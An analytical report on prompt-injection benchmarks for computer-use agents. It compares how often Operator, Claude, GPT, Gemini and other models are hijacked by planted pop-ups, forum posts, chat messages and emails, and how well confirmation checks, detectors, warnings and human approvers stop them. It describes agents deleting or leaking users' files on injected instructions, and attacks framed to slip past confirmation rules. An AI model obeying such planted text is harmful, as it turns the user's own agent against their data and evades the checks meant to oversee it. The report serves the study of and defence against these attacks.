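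The safety check missed one of 77 injection attempts from OpenAI's red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break the system. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or 0.3%. At that rate, a task of 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of a needless halt, if the alarms were independent. OpenAI also reports that, after one session turned up new attacks, it raised the share caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The lower figure may be a better guide to how well the check catches new attacks. In an average RedTeamCUA run, the two checks together stopped 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This result is only loosely comparable with OpenAI's figures, because Liao and colleagues used the model through Microsoft's Azure service and gave it a full desktop. The consumer product worked in a browser, and on sensitive sites such as email it paused whenever the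 user looked away.

Operator's confirmation rules may also leave a gap. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of Operator's system prompt, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted. The prompt instructs the model to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including deletions, sending messages and moving files, but not before intermediate steps. RedTeamCUA's injections present the harmful action as an intermediate step, so the model that Liao and colleagues tested could have run some injected commands without asking if it followed the same rule.

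A confirmation request can also repeat the attacker's false claims. In OpenAI's example of a successfully mitigated injection, a user asks Operator to check their email. Operator reports a message from the user, with a link to a survey they supposedly wanted it to complete, and asks whether to proceed. Operator stops for confirmation but accepts the claim that the user sent the message, so someone reading quickly might well approve.

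### How often people say yes

No published test has measured how Operator's users respond to its checks during an injection, but several recent studies have measured how people respond to other agents.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most permission requests in the company's programming agent. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but most of them are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they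 were not working on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

People without a software background did better in a smaller study, but still let many unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and allowed about 60%. This group saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, so fatigue from repeated requests cannot fully explain why participants allowed unwanted actions. The unwanted actions came from the agent, not an attacker.

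*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that in 105 of 290 reports of agent misuse, user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a script gives the script's name but not its contents.

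In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes that favour the seller. Supervised agents avoided more of these traps than agents working alone, but the supervisors focused too narrowly on the agent's actions, found the work tiring and still missed some traps.

These results can be turned into a rough estimate for Operator. If a user waves through a share *a* of the checks that would have stopped an attack, the average single-run rate is

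attack success rate = 2.9% + *a* × 14.8 points.

The rate would be 8.9% for a user who approves 40% of them, as in Yan's study, and 15.7% for one who approves 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. The second figure is close to the 17.8% for a user who approves everything.

The higher estimate is probably too pessimistic for Operator, because it assumes that people treat an explicit warning of an attack like a routine request for permission. In the fifty end-to-end cases that Liao and colleagues examined by hand, the safety check stopped 30 attacks and the confirmation check stopped three. People are less likely to get used to dismissing a warning that appears on 0.3% of ordinary screens than a question that appears before every email. If they heed the warnings and ignore only the confirmations, Operator's rate would rise little above 2.9%. If they also dismiss the warnings, most of the protection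 would be lost. The approval studies did not test this kind of warning, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that a version of o3 would replace the GPT-4o-based model in Operator (OpenAI, 2025). The developer version, which Liao and colleagues had tested, stayed on GPT-4o. Injections succeeded against the new model in 20% of scenarios, compared with 23% for the old one, a difference of about one scenario in 31. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that required it, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction. OpenAI left the injection detector, which it called the primary layer of defence, unchanged. RedTeamCUA's figures for Operator therefore describe the developer version, not the updated product.

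### Changes to the request and the screen

Liao and colleagues also varied how much the user delegated. A vague request might ask for a package and point to a post that explains how to install it, while a detailed one also names the tool to use. In another version, the user wanted the agent only to find and report the command, without running anything, and all the injections were in plain language. All the rates below count success in at least one of three runs.

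| Agent | Vague request | Detailed request | Report only | Accessibility tree added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generic framework | 66.8% | 65.5% | 37.0% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generic framework | 45.6% | 37.3% | 11.6% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generic framework | 44.2% | 34.8% | 0.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's tools | 34.4% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's tools | 47.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 38.7% |
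| Operator, checks ignored | 41.4% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 20.7% |
| Operator, checks on | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Detailed requests lowered the rate for every agent, though barely for GPT-4o. They helped Operator most. With the checks ignored, its rate on forum posts with planted code fell from 31.9% to 2.8%. A detailed request already specifies the command to run, so the agent has less reason to follow a post claiming that another must come first.

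Asking only for a report had a much larger effect. Both Claude models with Anthropic's tools went from 28–48% to zero, and Operator came close to zero even with its checks ignored. GPT-4o still completed the attack in 37% of cases, although the user had told it not to run anything. The other agents were at risk mostly when the request allowed them to act on what they read. An injected command then looks like part of the task, and a model that refused every command it read could not do what the user asked.

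The accessibility tree seems to have helped all the agents resist injections, except Operator with its checks on, where the difference is negligible. Liao and colleagues suspect that models recognise an injection more easily when they can read it as text. However, the published rates with the tree fit totals of about 215 cases, a quarter of the benchmark, while the rates without it come from nearly all the cases. If that quarter was easier or harder than the rest, the selection explains part of the difference. In the pop-up tests of 2024, by contrast, the text in the tree sometimes made the agents more likely to obey.

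The tree also lowered task completion, mainly for the specialised agents. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's tools completed 84.4% of users' tasks with the tree and 96.2% without it, while Operator completed 60.6% with it and 76.8% without it. The adapted models' completion rates each fell by less than 4 points. Specialised agents learn to work from screenshots, which may explain the difference.

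### Added defences

To test defences, Liao and colleagues took the fifty cases with the highest attack success across all the agents. They added a paragraph to the system prompt that warned of malicious instructions on web pages and told the agent to keep to the user's goal. With the warning, attack success fell by roughly half. It dropped from 100% to near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's tools, and from 94% to near 50% for Operator without checks. Because the cases were chosen for their high attack success, some of the fall might have happened without the warning.

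Separate detectors did worse. LlamaFirewall, a set of safety tools from Meta, includes a small classifier that reads text for signs of an attack, and it flagged none of the fifty pages. PromptArmor asks a general language model whether the input contains an injection. Its results varied widely with the model and the form of the input:

| Model used by PromptArmor | Detected from the accessibility tree | Detected from the screenshot |
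|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 10% |

Both tools had performed well on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call software functions and read the results as text. RedTeamCUA's injections are harder to spot because they appear on pages where users expect instructions and look like part of them. The results also suggest that OpenAI's 99% figure may not apply to other attacks, since detectors that score highly on one set of attacks can miss nearly all of another.

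Training a model to ignore injections was not enough either. Meta SecAlign, an open 70-billion-parameter model trained for this purpose, attempted 52% of the fifty attacks and completed 32%. It reads only text, so it had to work from the accessibility tree, and it completed only 68% of ordinary tasks. Its lower attack success rate is therefore partly due to limited skill.

### The benchmark in 2026

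Another group has since run the benchmark on much newer models. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a computer-use model from the Chinese company Alibaba and compared it with three others. All four worked only from screenshots and acted by mouse and keyboard.

| Model | User's task completed | Attack success rate | On ownCloud | On RocketChat | On the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
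| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 15.6% | 37.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | 74.0% | 16.4% | 27.1% | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.7 | 70.5% | 36.6% | 50.3% | 24.7% | 34.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of its users' tasks than any other model and was hijacked in about six of 864 cases, so poor ability does not explain its low attack success rate. Qwen-CUA, which the team trained for computer use, had less than half the attack success rate of the team's Qwen3.7 and completed slightly more tasks. In this comparison the model with specialised training was more resistant, which was not true of the Claude models of 2025.

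The averages combine platforms with very different rates. More than a third of the shared documents hijacked GPT-5.5, but few forum posts or chat messages did. Bai and colleagues warn that the low rates on RocketChat are hard to interpret because the four models completed only 29% to 48% of their users' tasks there.

Comparing this table with the earlier one does not establish that GPT-5.5 is twice as easy to hijack as Operator was. A different team ran these models, and its step limit, its rule for counting repeated runs and its treatment of safety checks may differ from those of Liao and colleagues. The attack text was also public by then, so developers could have trained their models against it.

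## The same fifty attacks on successive models

The Qwen-CUA team's rerun of RedTeamCUA compared several companies' models at one point in 2026. The original benchmark also includes a smaller comparison of one company's models over time. Liao and colleagues ran the fifty high-success cases from their defence tests end to end on seven configurations. Five were Claude models that Anthropic released over about a year, all run with Anthropic's computer-use tools. The other two were Operator with its checks on and Operator with its checks ignored.

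In the main test, a script opened the right page for the agent. In this test, a user who wanted to install a package said only that a certain section of the forum had a relevant post, and the agent had to find it. The limit was fifty steps per run instead of ten. The system prompt still included some directions, such as the address of the file-sharing site and how to list the forums alphabetically.

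Liao and colleagues then read the record of each run and classified its outcome. An agent ignored an injection if it simply carried on with the user's task, and detected it if it stated that it had found an attack and avoided the harmful action. It failed to finish if it said it would follow the injected instruction but lacked the skill to do so. The 95% intervals in the last column use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

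| Agent | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Failed to finish | Stopped abruptly | Detected it | Halted by Operator's checks | Attack succeeded | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks on | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 5 of 50 | 10% (4–21%) |
| Operator, checks ignored | 11 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 of 50 | 42% (29–56%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | – | 25 of 50 | 50% (37–63%) |
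| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | – | 24 of 50 | 48% (35–61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | – | 30 of 50 | 60% (46–72%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 38 of 46 | 83% (69–91%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | – | 25 of 50 | 50% (37–63%) |

The outcomes in Sonnet 4.5's row add up to 47, although its published rate is out of 50, and Opus 4.5's row has only 46 cases. Liao and colleagues don't explain either gap. Depending on how the missing cases turned out, the rate over all fifty would be between 60% and 66% for Sonnet 4.5 and between 76% and 84% for Opus 4.5.

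### Which changes are larger than chance

In order of release, the rates are 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48% for Opus 4, 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 83% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for Opus 4.6. The first two differ by a single case. The rise from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is also weak evidence of a real difference, since two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 is borderline. Chance would produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time on the published figures, but 9% of the time if the four missing Opus 4.5 cases were all failed attacks. The evidence for the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is much stronger. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time, or less than 1% if the missing cases were failures.

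The release order also mixes two product lines, the mid-sized Sonnet models and the larger Opus models. Within the Sonnet line, the rate went from 50% to 60%, which chance could easily explain. Within the Opus line, it rose from 48% to 83% and then fell to 50%, and both changes are too large for chance to explain.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, which is not quite right. All the models faced the same fifty cases, so comparing the models case by case would be more precise. But the cases reuse the same few attacker goals and user requests, so they provide less information than fifty unrelated attacks would.

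Operator's two rows show roughly how noisy the results are. Ignoring the checks should not change how well the model finds a page, yet it missed the page 4 times in one set of runs and 11 times in the other. A difference of six or seven cases in one column is therefore weak evidence on its own.

### Starting on the page and finding it

Three of the configurations also ran on these fifty cases in the decoupled setting, where their rates were two to nearly five times as high. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the agents' limited ability, for instance failing to reach the page. But the decoupled rate includes any case where the attack succeeded in at least one of three runs, while the end-to-end breakdown gives each case one outcome, which suggests one run.

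A rough calculation separates the two effects. In the main test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average single-run rate was 75% of its any-of-three rate. For Operator, the ratio was 57% with its checks ignored and 39% with them on. Multiplying the decoupled rates by these ratios gives estimated single-run rates, and multiplying those by the share of end-to-end runs that reached the injection gives expected end-to-end rates.

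| Agent | Decoupled, any of three runs | Estimate for one run | Expected end to end | Observed end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks on | 46% | 18% | 16% | 10% |
| Operator, checks ignored | 94% | 54% | 42% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 75% | 53% | 50% |

The estimates come close to the observed rates, so getting lost and having only one try seem to explain most of the difference between the decoupled and end-to-end rates. For Operator with its checks ignored, the counting rule matters more than navigation, accounting for about 40 of the 52 points. The outcome table supports this, because the agent ignored 16 injections end to end but had obeyed at least 13 of them in one or more of its three decoupled runs, where only three of the fifty never worked. The estimate probably overstates the effect of counting somewhat, since the attacks that succeed most often are also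 likely to be the most consistent.

Liao and colleagues report only end-to-end rates, not decoupled ones, for Opus 4 and its successors. They ran Opus 4 only end to end because it was expensive. For these models, only the hand-sorted outcomes distinguish an agent that resisted from one that got lost.

### Two agents at 50%

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate, but the attacks on them failed for different reasons. 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injection in 15 cases, reached it but did not act on it in 3, and began the attack but failed to finish it in 7. Opus 4.6 always reached the injection and finished every attack it began. Attacks on it failed only in the 25 cases where it noticed the injection.

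The difference is easier to see with a third factor added to the product used for WASP:

attack success rate = share that reached the injection × share of those that began to obey × share of those that finished.

| Agent | Reached the injection | Began to obey | Finished | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks ignored | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
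| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit into this table because ten of its runs stopped abruptly. The published definition of this outcome is only that the agent stopped and took no further action, so the cause might be a safeguard, a software fault or the model giving up. In the 37 other runs on record, Sonnet 4.5 always reached the injection, began to obey it in 35 and finished in 30, or 81%. If software faults stopped the ten runs, Sonnet 4.5 was about as easy to hijack as Opus 4.5, and the jump in vulnerability came one release earlier than the headline rates suggest.

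### When the accidental protection went

WASP predicted in 2025 that agents would become easier to exploit as they got better at completing the attacker's task, and this happened with the Opus models. The attack success rate rose by 35 points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Runs that got lost or failed to finish fell from 17 of 50 to 3 of 46, which accounts for about 27 of those points. The other 7 or so come from Opus 4.5 ignoring or detecting fewer injections (5 of 46, against 9 of 50), a difference that could be chance. So about four fifths of the rise came from greater skill, and there is no good evidence that the newer model was more willing to obey.

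Most of that skill went into finding the page. WASP's prediction was about completing attacks the agent had already begun, and agents had less room to improve at that here because the fifty cases are easy to finish. In the main test, no agent completed a file theft through the forum or the file-sharing site, so the fifty most successful attacks must consist mainly of deletions and other harm that takes a command or two. An agent that is better at long tasks would presumably improve more at thefts, which these fifty cases hardly test.

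Opus 4.6 no longer had the accidental protection, so detecting injections was its only remaining defence. If it had resisted them only as often as Opus 4.5 did, its attack success rate would have been about 89%. Instead, it explicitly flagged 25 of the 50 injections as attacks in its reasoning and kept to the user's instructions. Liao and colleagues attribute this to more advanced defences against injection, and Anthropic does train its models to resist such attacks. But Opus 4.6 was also the most capable computer-use model they tested, and a model that reasons better might spot a suspicious instruction without special training. These tests can't separate the two explanations, because skill and training against injections changed together across the models.

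There is some evidence that resistance doesn't simply follow from skill. Operator with its checks ignored reached the page as often as Opus 4 (78% each) but then began to obey less often, 59% of the time against 77%. With samples of 39, that gap could be due to chance. Operator differed more clearly from 3.7 Sonnet, which began to obey in 32 of the 35 cases where it reached the page, compared with 23 of 39 for Operator.

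Detection outside the model protected Operator more than the model's own resistance did. The checks halted 33 runs, but successful attacks fell by only 16, from 21 to 5. Some of the halted runs must have been ones where the model would have ignored the injection anyway. In those runs, the user would be interrupted but would still learn that the page was hostile.

Follow-up work by the same university group suggests that an outside check need not stop the task. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that compares each proposed action with the user's request before it runs. A quick check passes obvious steps, and doubtful ones get a longer analysis. If an action doesn't serve the user's task, the reviewer explains why and the agent tries again. The reviewer lowered the attack success rate on RedTeamCUA by more than 90%, and it preserved or improved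 the agent's success rate on OSWorld's ordinary tasks.

That is a far better result than the detectors described earlier achieved on these attacks. LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor look for planted text, whereas the reviewer checks whether an action, such as deleting a folder, helps with the user's task, such as installing a package. On 2,264 actions that people had labelled, its best version caught 77% of those that strayed from the user's task, and 10% of its alarms were false. An attack usually takes several actions, though, such as opening a terminal, typing a command and running it, so a reviewer that misses one may catch the next. If it missed each of two steps independently 23% of the time, it would miss both in about 5% of cases. An attacker who wrote the injection with the reviewer in mind might get past it more often.

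### How far the series generalises

The fifty cases were the most successful ones, so the rates in this series don't estimate how often an agent would obey injections from the benchmark as a whole. The selection used results from Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not from the four later models, which probably makes the later ones look better. This would tend to hide a rise in vulnerability, so it can't explain why Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessors. It can't explain the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 either, since the selection didn't use results from either model.

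The fixed text is a more serious problem for interpreting the fall. Every injection follows the same template, and the benchmark had been public for months when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The model may have learned to recognise this kind of wording, either from the benchmark or from similar attacks, without becoming as good at recognising other kinds. Its failures fit this explanation as well as any other, because it carried out the instruction in full whenever it did not call the text an attack.

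The trend covers only Anthropic's models. The only other agent in the series is OpenAI's Operator, so the table has no successive OpenAI models to compare.

Later tests by another team, reported in *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), help with the question of selection because they used fifty of the benchmark's forum cases drawn at random, with the original fixed text. The attack succeeded in 16% of cases on Opus 4.6, 4% on Opus 4.8 and none on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task, but this probably matters little because most hijacked agents in both studies did so.

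Opus 4.6's drop from 50% to 16% is about what we would expect from how the cases were chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's decoupled rate was 100% on the selected fifty and 38% over all the forum cases, a ratio of 2.6, and dividing 50% by 2.6 gives 19%. This is only a rough check, because the ratio would be somewhat smaller for a model that played no part in the selection. It suggests that both figures can be right for Opus 4.6, and that the 50% is better read as its rate on a set of unusually effective attacks.

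The attacks succeeded in eight cases on Opus 4.6 and two on Opus 4.8, a difference that chance could just about produce. However, the low count for Opus 4.8 agrees with the Qwen-CUA team's result of about six successful attacks on that model in the whole benchmark. By mid-2026, fixed attack text from 2025 had nearly stopped working on the newest Claude model. When Xiong and colleagues let the attack text adapt to each agent, with up to ten tries per case, the success rates were 54% on Opus 4.6, 24% on Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

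## One Claude model in two frameworks: VPI-Bench

Cao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore built VPI-Bench and used it to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both Anthropic's computer-use framework and Browser-Use, an open-source framework for browser agents. On an imitation shopping site, the model completed 31.7% of the injected tasks in Anthropic's framework and 100% in Browser-Use. The same model's results differed much less between frameworks in RedTeamCUA. However, the two VPI-Bench runs used different test cases, which could account for much of the gap.

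### Five imitation websites

The benchmark has 306 cases on working sites modelled on Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News and Messenger, and on an email client. The planted instructions appear in pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites, in a chat message on the Messenger copy, and in an email in the email client. They are visible on the screen and also in the page's code, so they reach both agents that look at screenshots and agents that read the code. Unlike in the pop-up tests of 2024, the attacker knows neither the user's request nor the kind of agent. A person would easily notice most of these injections, but the benchmark assumes that the user has handed over the task and is not watching.

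The users' requests are short and ordinary, such as buying the cheapest glasses, booking a cheap hotel in New York or summarising the day's news. About a fifth of the injected tasks leak private data, a quarter make unauthorised changes such as deleting files, and the rest do both. The agent starts on the page or receives a link to it, so it is unlikely to get lost.

The three judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which were also among the models tested. Individually, they were 91% to 97% accurate at judging attempts on 100 hand-labelled runs, slightly less accurate than their majority vote.

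An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every step of the injected task, so the success rate understates the harm. If the instruction is to upload a private file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads the file counts as having attempted the attack, even though the attacker already has the data.

### The same model, two sets of results

The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, averaged over three runs. The last row is calculated from the published rates and the number of cases on each site.

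| Site | Cases, Anthropic's framework | Attempt rate | Success rate | Cases, Browser-Use | Attempt rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 60 | 47.8% | 31.7% | 19 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Travel | 60 | 59.4% | 36.7% | 19 | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| News | 60 | 19.4% | 16.7% | 19 | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Chat | 13 | 59.0% | 46.2% | 10 | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 26 | 38.5% | 37.2% | 20 | 41.7% | 36.7% |
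| All cases | 219 | 42.8% | 30.4% | 87 | 77.8% | 74.7% |

The gaps on the three pop-up sites are far too large to be due to chance. On the shopping site, the 95% interval for Anthropic's framework runs from about 21% to 44%, while Browser-Use's starts at 83%. In chat, Anthropic's framework had the higher rate, but the comparison is only about six successes in 13 cases against two in ten, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The email rates are nearly equal. All the good evidence that the framework mattered therefore comes from pop-ups.

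Claude started fewer of the pop-up attacks in Anthropic's framework than in Browser-Use, and completed a smaller share of those it started. On the shopping site, it started 47.8% of them in Anthropic's framework and completed about two thirds of those. In Browser-Use, it started and completed every one.

### Anthropic's defence layer

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates in Anthropic's framework to Anthropic's training of the model to resist injections and to the classifiers that scan what its computer-use tools return. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they list the browser agents as having no defence methods.

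That description doesn't quite fit Claude, because training changes the model itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same training in both frameworks. Training could explain the gap only if it worked less well outside Anthropic's tools, perhaps because Anthropic trained the model on the screenshots and commands those tools use.

The classifiers are a better candidate, since they came with Anthropic's tools but not with Browser-Use. They steered the model to ask the user for confirmation, but VPI-Bench had no user to answer. A run that paused to ask would probably have ended there and counted as resistance. Anthropic warned developers that the extra protection was not ideal for uses without a person in the loop.

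Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports its safety tests, allows a rough estimate of how much the layer could have helped. On 176 tasks with injections, the model avoided 74% of the attacks without mitigations and 88% with them, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The mitigations therefore cut successful attacks by just over half, from 26% to 12%. They included training as well as classifiers, so the classifiers' own contribution was probably smaller.

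To explain the whole gap in VPI-Bench, the classifiers would have had to stop 68% of the successful attacks on the shopping site, 63% on the travel site and 83% on the news site. That is more than one would expect from Anthropic's figures, but the effect of such classifiers varies widely. When Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a browser, the attack success rate was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.7% with its old safeguards (a 22% reduction) and 2.0% with improved ones (an 86% reduction). A classifier that recognises one kind of pop-up may stop nearly all of them and still miss an instruction that looks like ordinary email. This would fit the VPI-Bench results, where Anthropic's framework had no visible advantage in chat and email.

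In RedTeamCUA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no safer with Anthropic's tools, which is some evidence against a strong general effect. If the classifiers were active in that test, they did little against text that blends into a page.

### Different cases and different powers

The two frameworks shared no test cases. Anthropic's framework ran the 219 cases that need access to the user's machine, and Browser-Use ran the 87 that need only a browser and a Google Drive account created for the test.

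On each pop-up site, the injected instructions in all 19 browser cases tell the agent to fill in a form with the contents of a file on Drive, and 12 of them then tell it to delete or edit the file. Only 21 of the 60 computer-use cases involve filling in a form this way, using a local file instead. Another 21 involve uploading a local file, and 18 tell the agent to fetch instructions or a script from elsewhere and carry out commands on the machine. A model may well be more likely to treat a request on a shopping page as suspicious if it involves running a script than if it involves filling in a form.

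The difference in cases could account for the gap in success on two of the three sites. On the shopping site, Claude completed an average of 19 attacks per run. If all of these were form-filling cases, its success rate on them was 90% (19 of 21), close to its Browser-Use rate. On the travel site it completed 22, which could be every form-filling case and one other. On the news site it completed ten, so its success rate on form-filling cases was at most 48%, compared with 96.5% in Browser-Use. Something besides the type of injected task must have lowered the rate there.

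Those assumptions are extreme. Claude attempted about 29 attacks per run on the shopping site, so at least eight were not form-filling cases, and it would be odd for it to finish nearly all of one type and none of the others. The published rates are averages for each site, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the mix of cases. Running the 87 browser cases in Anthropic's framework, which includes a browser, would test this directly.

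The frameworks also gave Claude different views of the page. In Anthropic's framework, it worked from screenshots, while a browser agent can also read text from the page's code. That text could have made the pop-ups more effective, as text in the accessibility tree did in the 2024 tests.

The published results include no success rate for the user's own task, so Claude would have the same low attack rate whether it stopped working at every pop-up or closed the pop-ups and bought the glasses.

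### From Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The comparison between generations is cleaner, because both Claude models ran the same 219 cases in Anthropic's framework.

| Site | Attempt rate, 3.5 Sonnet | Attempt rate, 3.7 Sonnet | Success rate, 3.5 Sonnet | Success rate, 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 5.6% | 47.8% | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Travel | 17.8% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| News | 1.1% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
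| Chat | 53.9% | 59.0% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2% | 38.5% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The newer model was much easier to hijack with pop-ups. Across the three pop-up sites, the attempt rate rose from 8% to 42% and the success rate from 6% to 28%. The changes in chat and email amount to one or two cases and could be due to chance.

The success rate rose because Claude 3.7 Sonnet started five times as many pop-up attacks. Both models finished about two thirds of the attacks they started, so the rise did not come from the greater skill at finishing attacks that WASP had warned of. The later rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 in RedTeamCUA did come mostly from greater skill, so agents have become easier to hijack in at least two ways.

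Cao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the failed attacks by cause. On the travel site, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some awareness that the pop-up was malicious in 64.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model recognised email attacks in under 16% of cases.

It is unclear why recognition dropped. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more willing than its predecessor to continue with doubtful computer-use requests, and sometimes looked for a legitimate motive behind them. Those requests came from users, but a model with that habit might also assume a pop-up is legitimate. The two models also use different versions of Anthropic's computer-use tool, and its classifiers may have changed between them.

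The paper's headline attack success rate for computer-use agents, up to 51%, comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 13 chat cases. Over all 219 cases, that model's rate was about 13%, compared with 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ranking the two models by their worst site would wrongly make Claude 3.5 Sonnet look more vulnerable.

### Six models in Browser-Use

The other models ran only in Browser-Use, all on the same 87 cases. The first five columns give success rates, and the last two are calculated over all the cases.

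| Model | Shopping | Travel | News | Chat | Email | Success, all cases | Attempts, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% | 81% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 77% | 87% |
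| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% | 67% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% | 69% | 88% |

Every model began the injected task in at least 94.7% of cases on each pop-up site. Because these rates are so close to 100%, the pop-up results can't show which model resists better, and differences in how often the models completed the task there mostly reflect how well each one finishes tasks. The extreme case is UI-TARS, a small open-source agent tested separately, which started many of the injected tasks but finished none.

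In this framework, GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded equally often against both models on the travel site and more often against GPT-5 on the other four sites. Only the increase on the news site, from 49.1% to 96.5%, is clearly larger than chance would explain. It came from GPT-5's greater skill, because GPT-4o had already begun 94.7% of those attacks but finished only about half of them. WASP had predicted that more capable models would complete more of the attacks they begin.

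Claude stands out only in chat, where it attempted 23.3% of the attacks, compared with 63.3% to 86.7% for the other models. With only ten cases, Claude's gap with the lowest of the other models could be chance, but its gap with Gemini probably isn't. No classifiers protected Claude in Browser-Use, so any real advantage there came from the model.

### Warnings and timing

VPI-Bench also tested a system-prompt warning to ignore on-screen instructions that did not match the user's original intent. The warning was added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both frameworks, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Browser-Use. Attempt and success rates fell on some sites and rose on others. Similar warnings had roughly halved some of the rates in WASP and RedTeamCUA.

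With 10 to 20 browser cases per site, VPI-Bench would miss a modest benefit from the warning, though it should have detected a halving of the attack success rate on the pop-up sites. The warning may have failed because it leaves the agent to decide what matches the user's intent. An agent that mistakes a pop-up form for a step in buying glasses would see no conflict.

The position of an injection made no consistent difference either. In chat and email, the researchers compared injections visible in the agent's first screenshot with injections that came into view later, such as in the last email of the inbox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the late ones more often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the early ones, but both models obeyed at high rates in both positions.

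### What the user asked for

The largest effect within a single site came from changing the user's request. Half of the email cases ask the agent to reply to the user's emails and the other half ask it to summarise them, with the same injected tasks in both halves. In Browser-Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the injected task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%) when replying and 5 of 30 (16.7%) when summarising. Each half has only ten distinct cases, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

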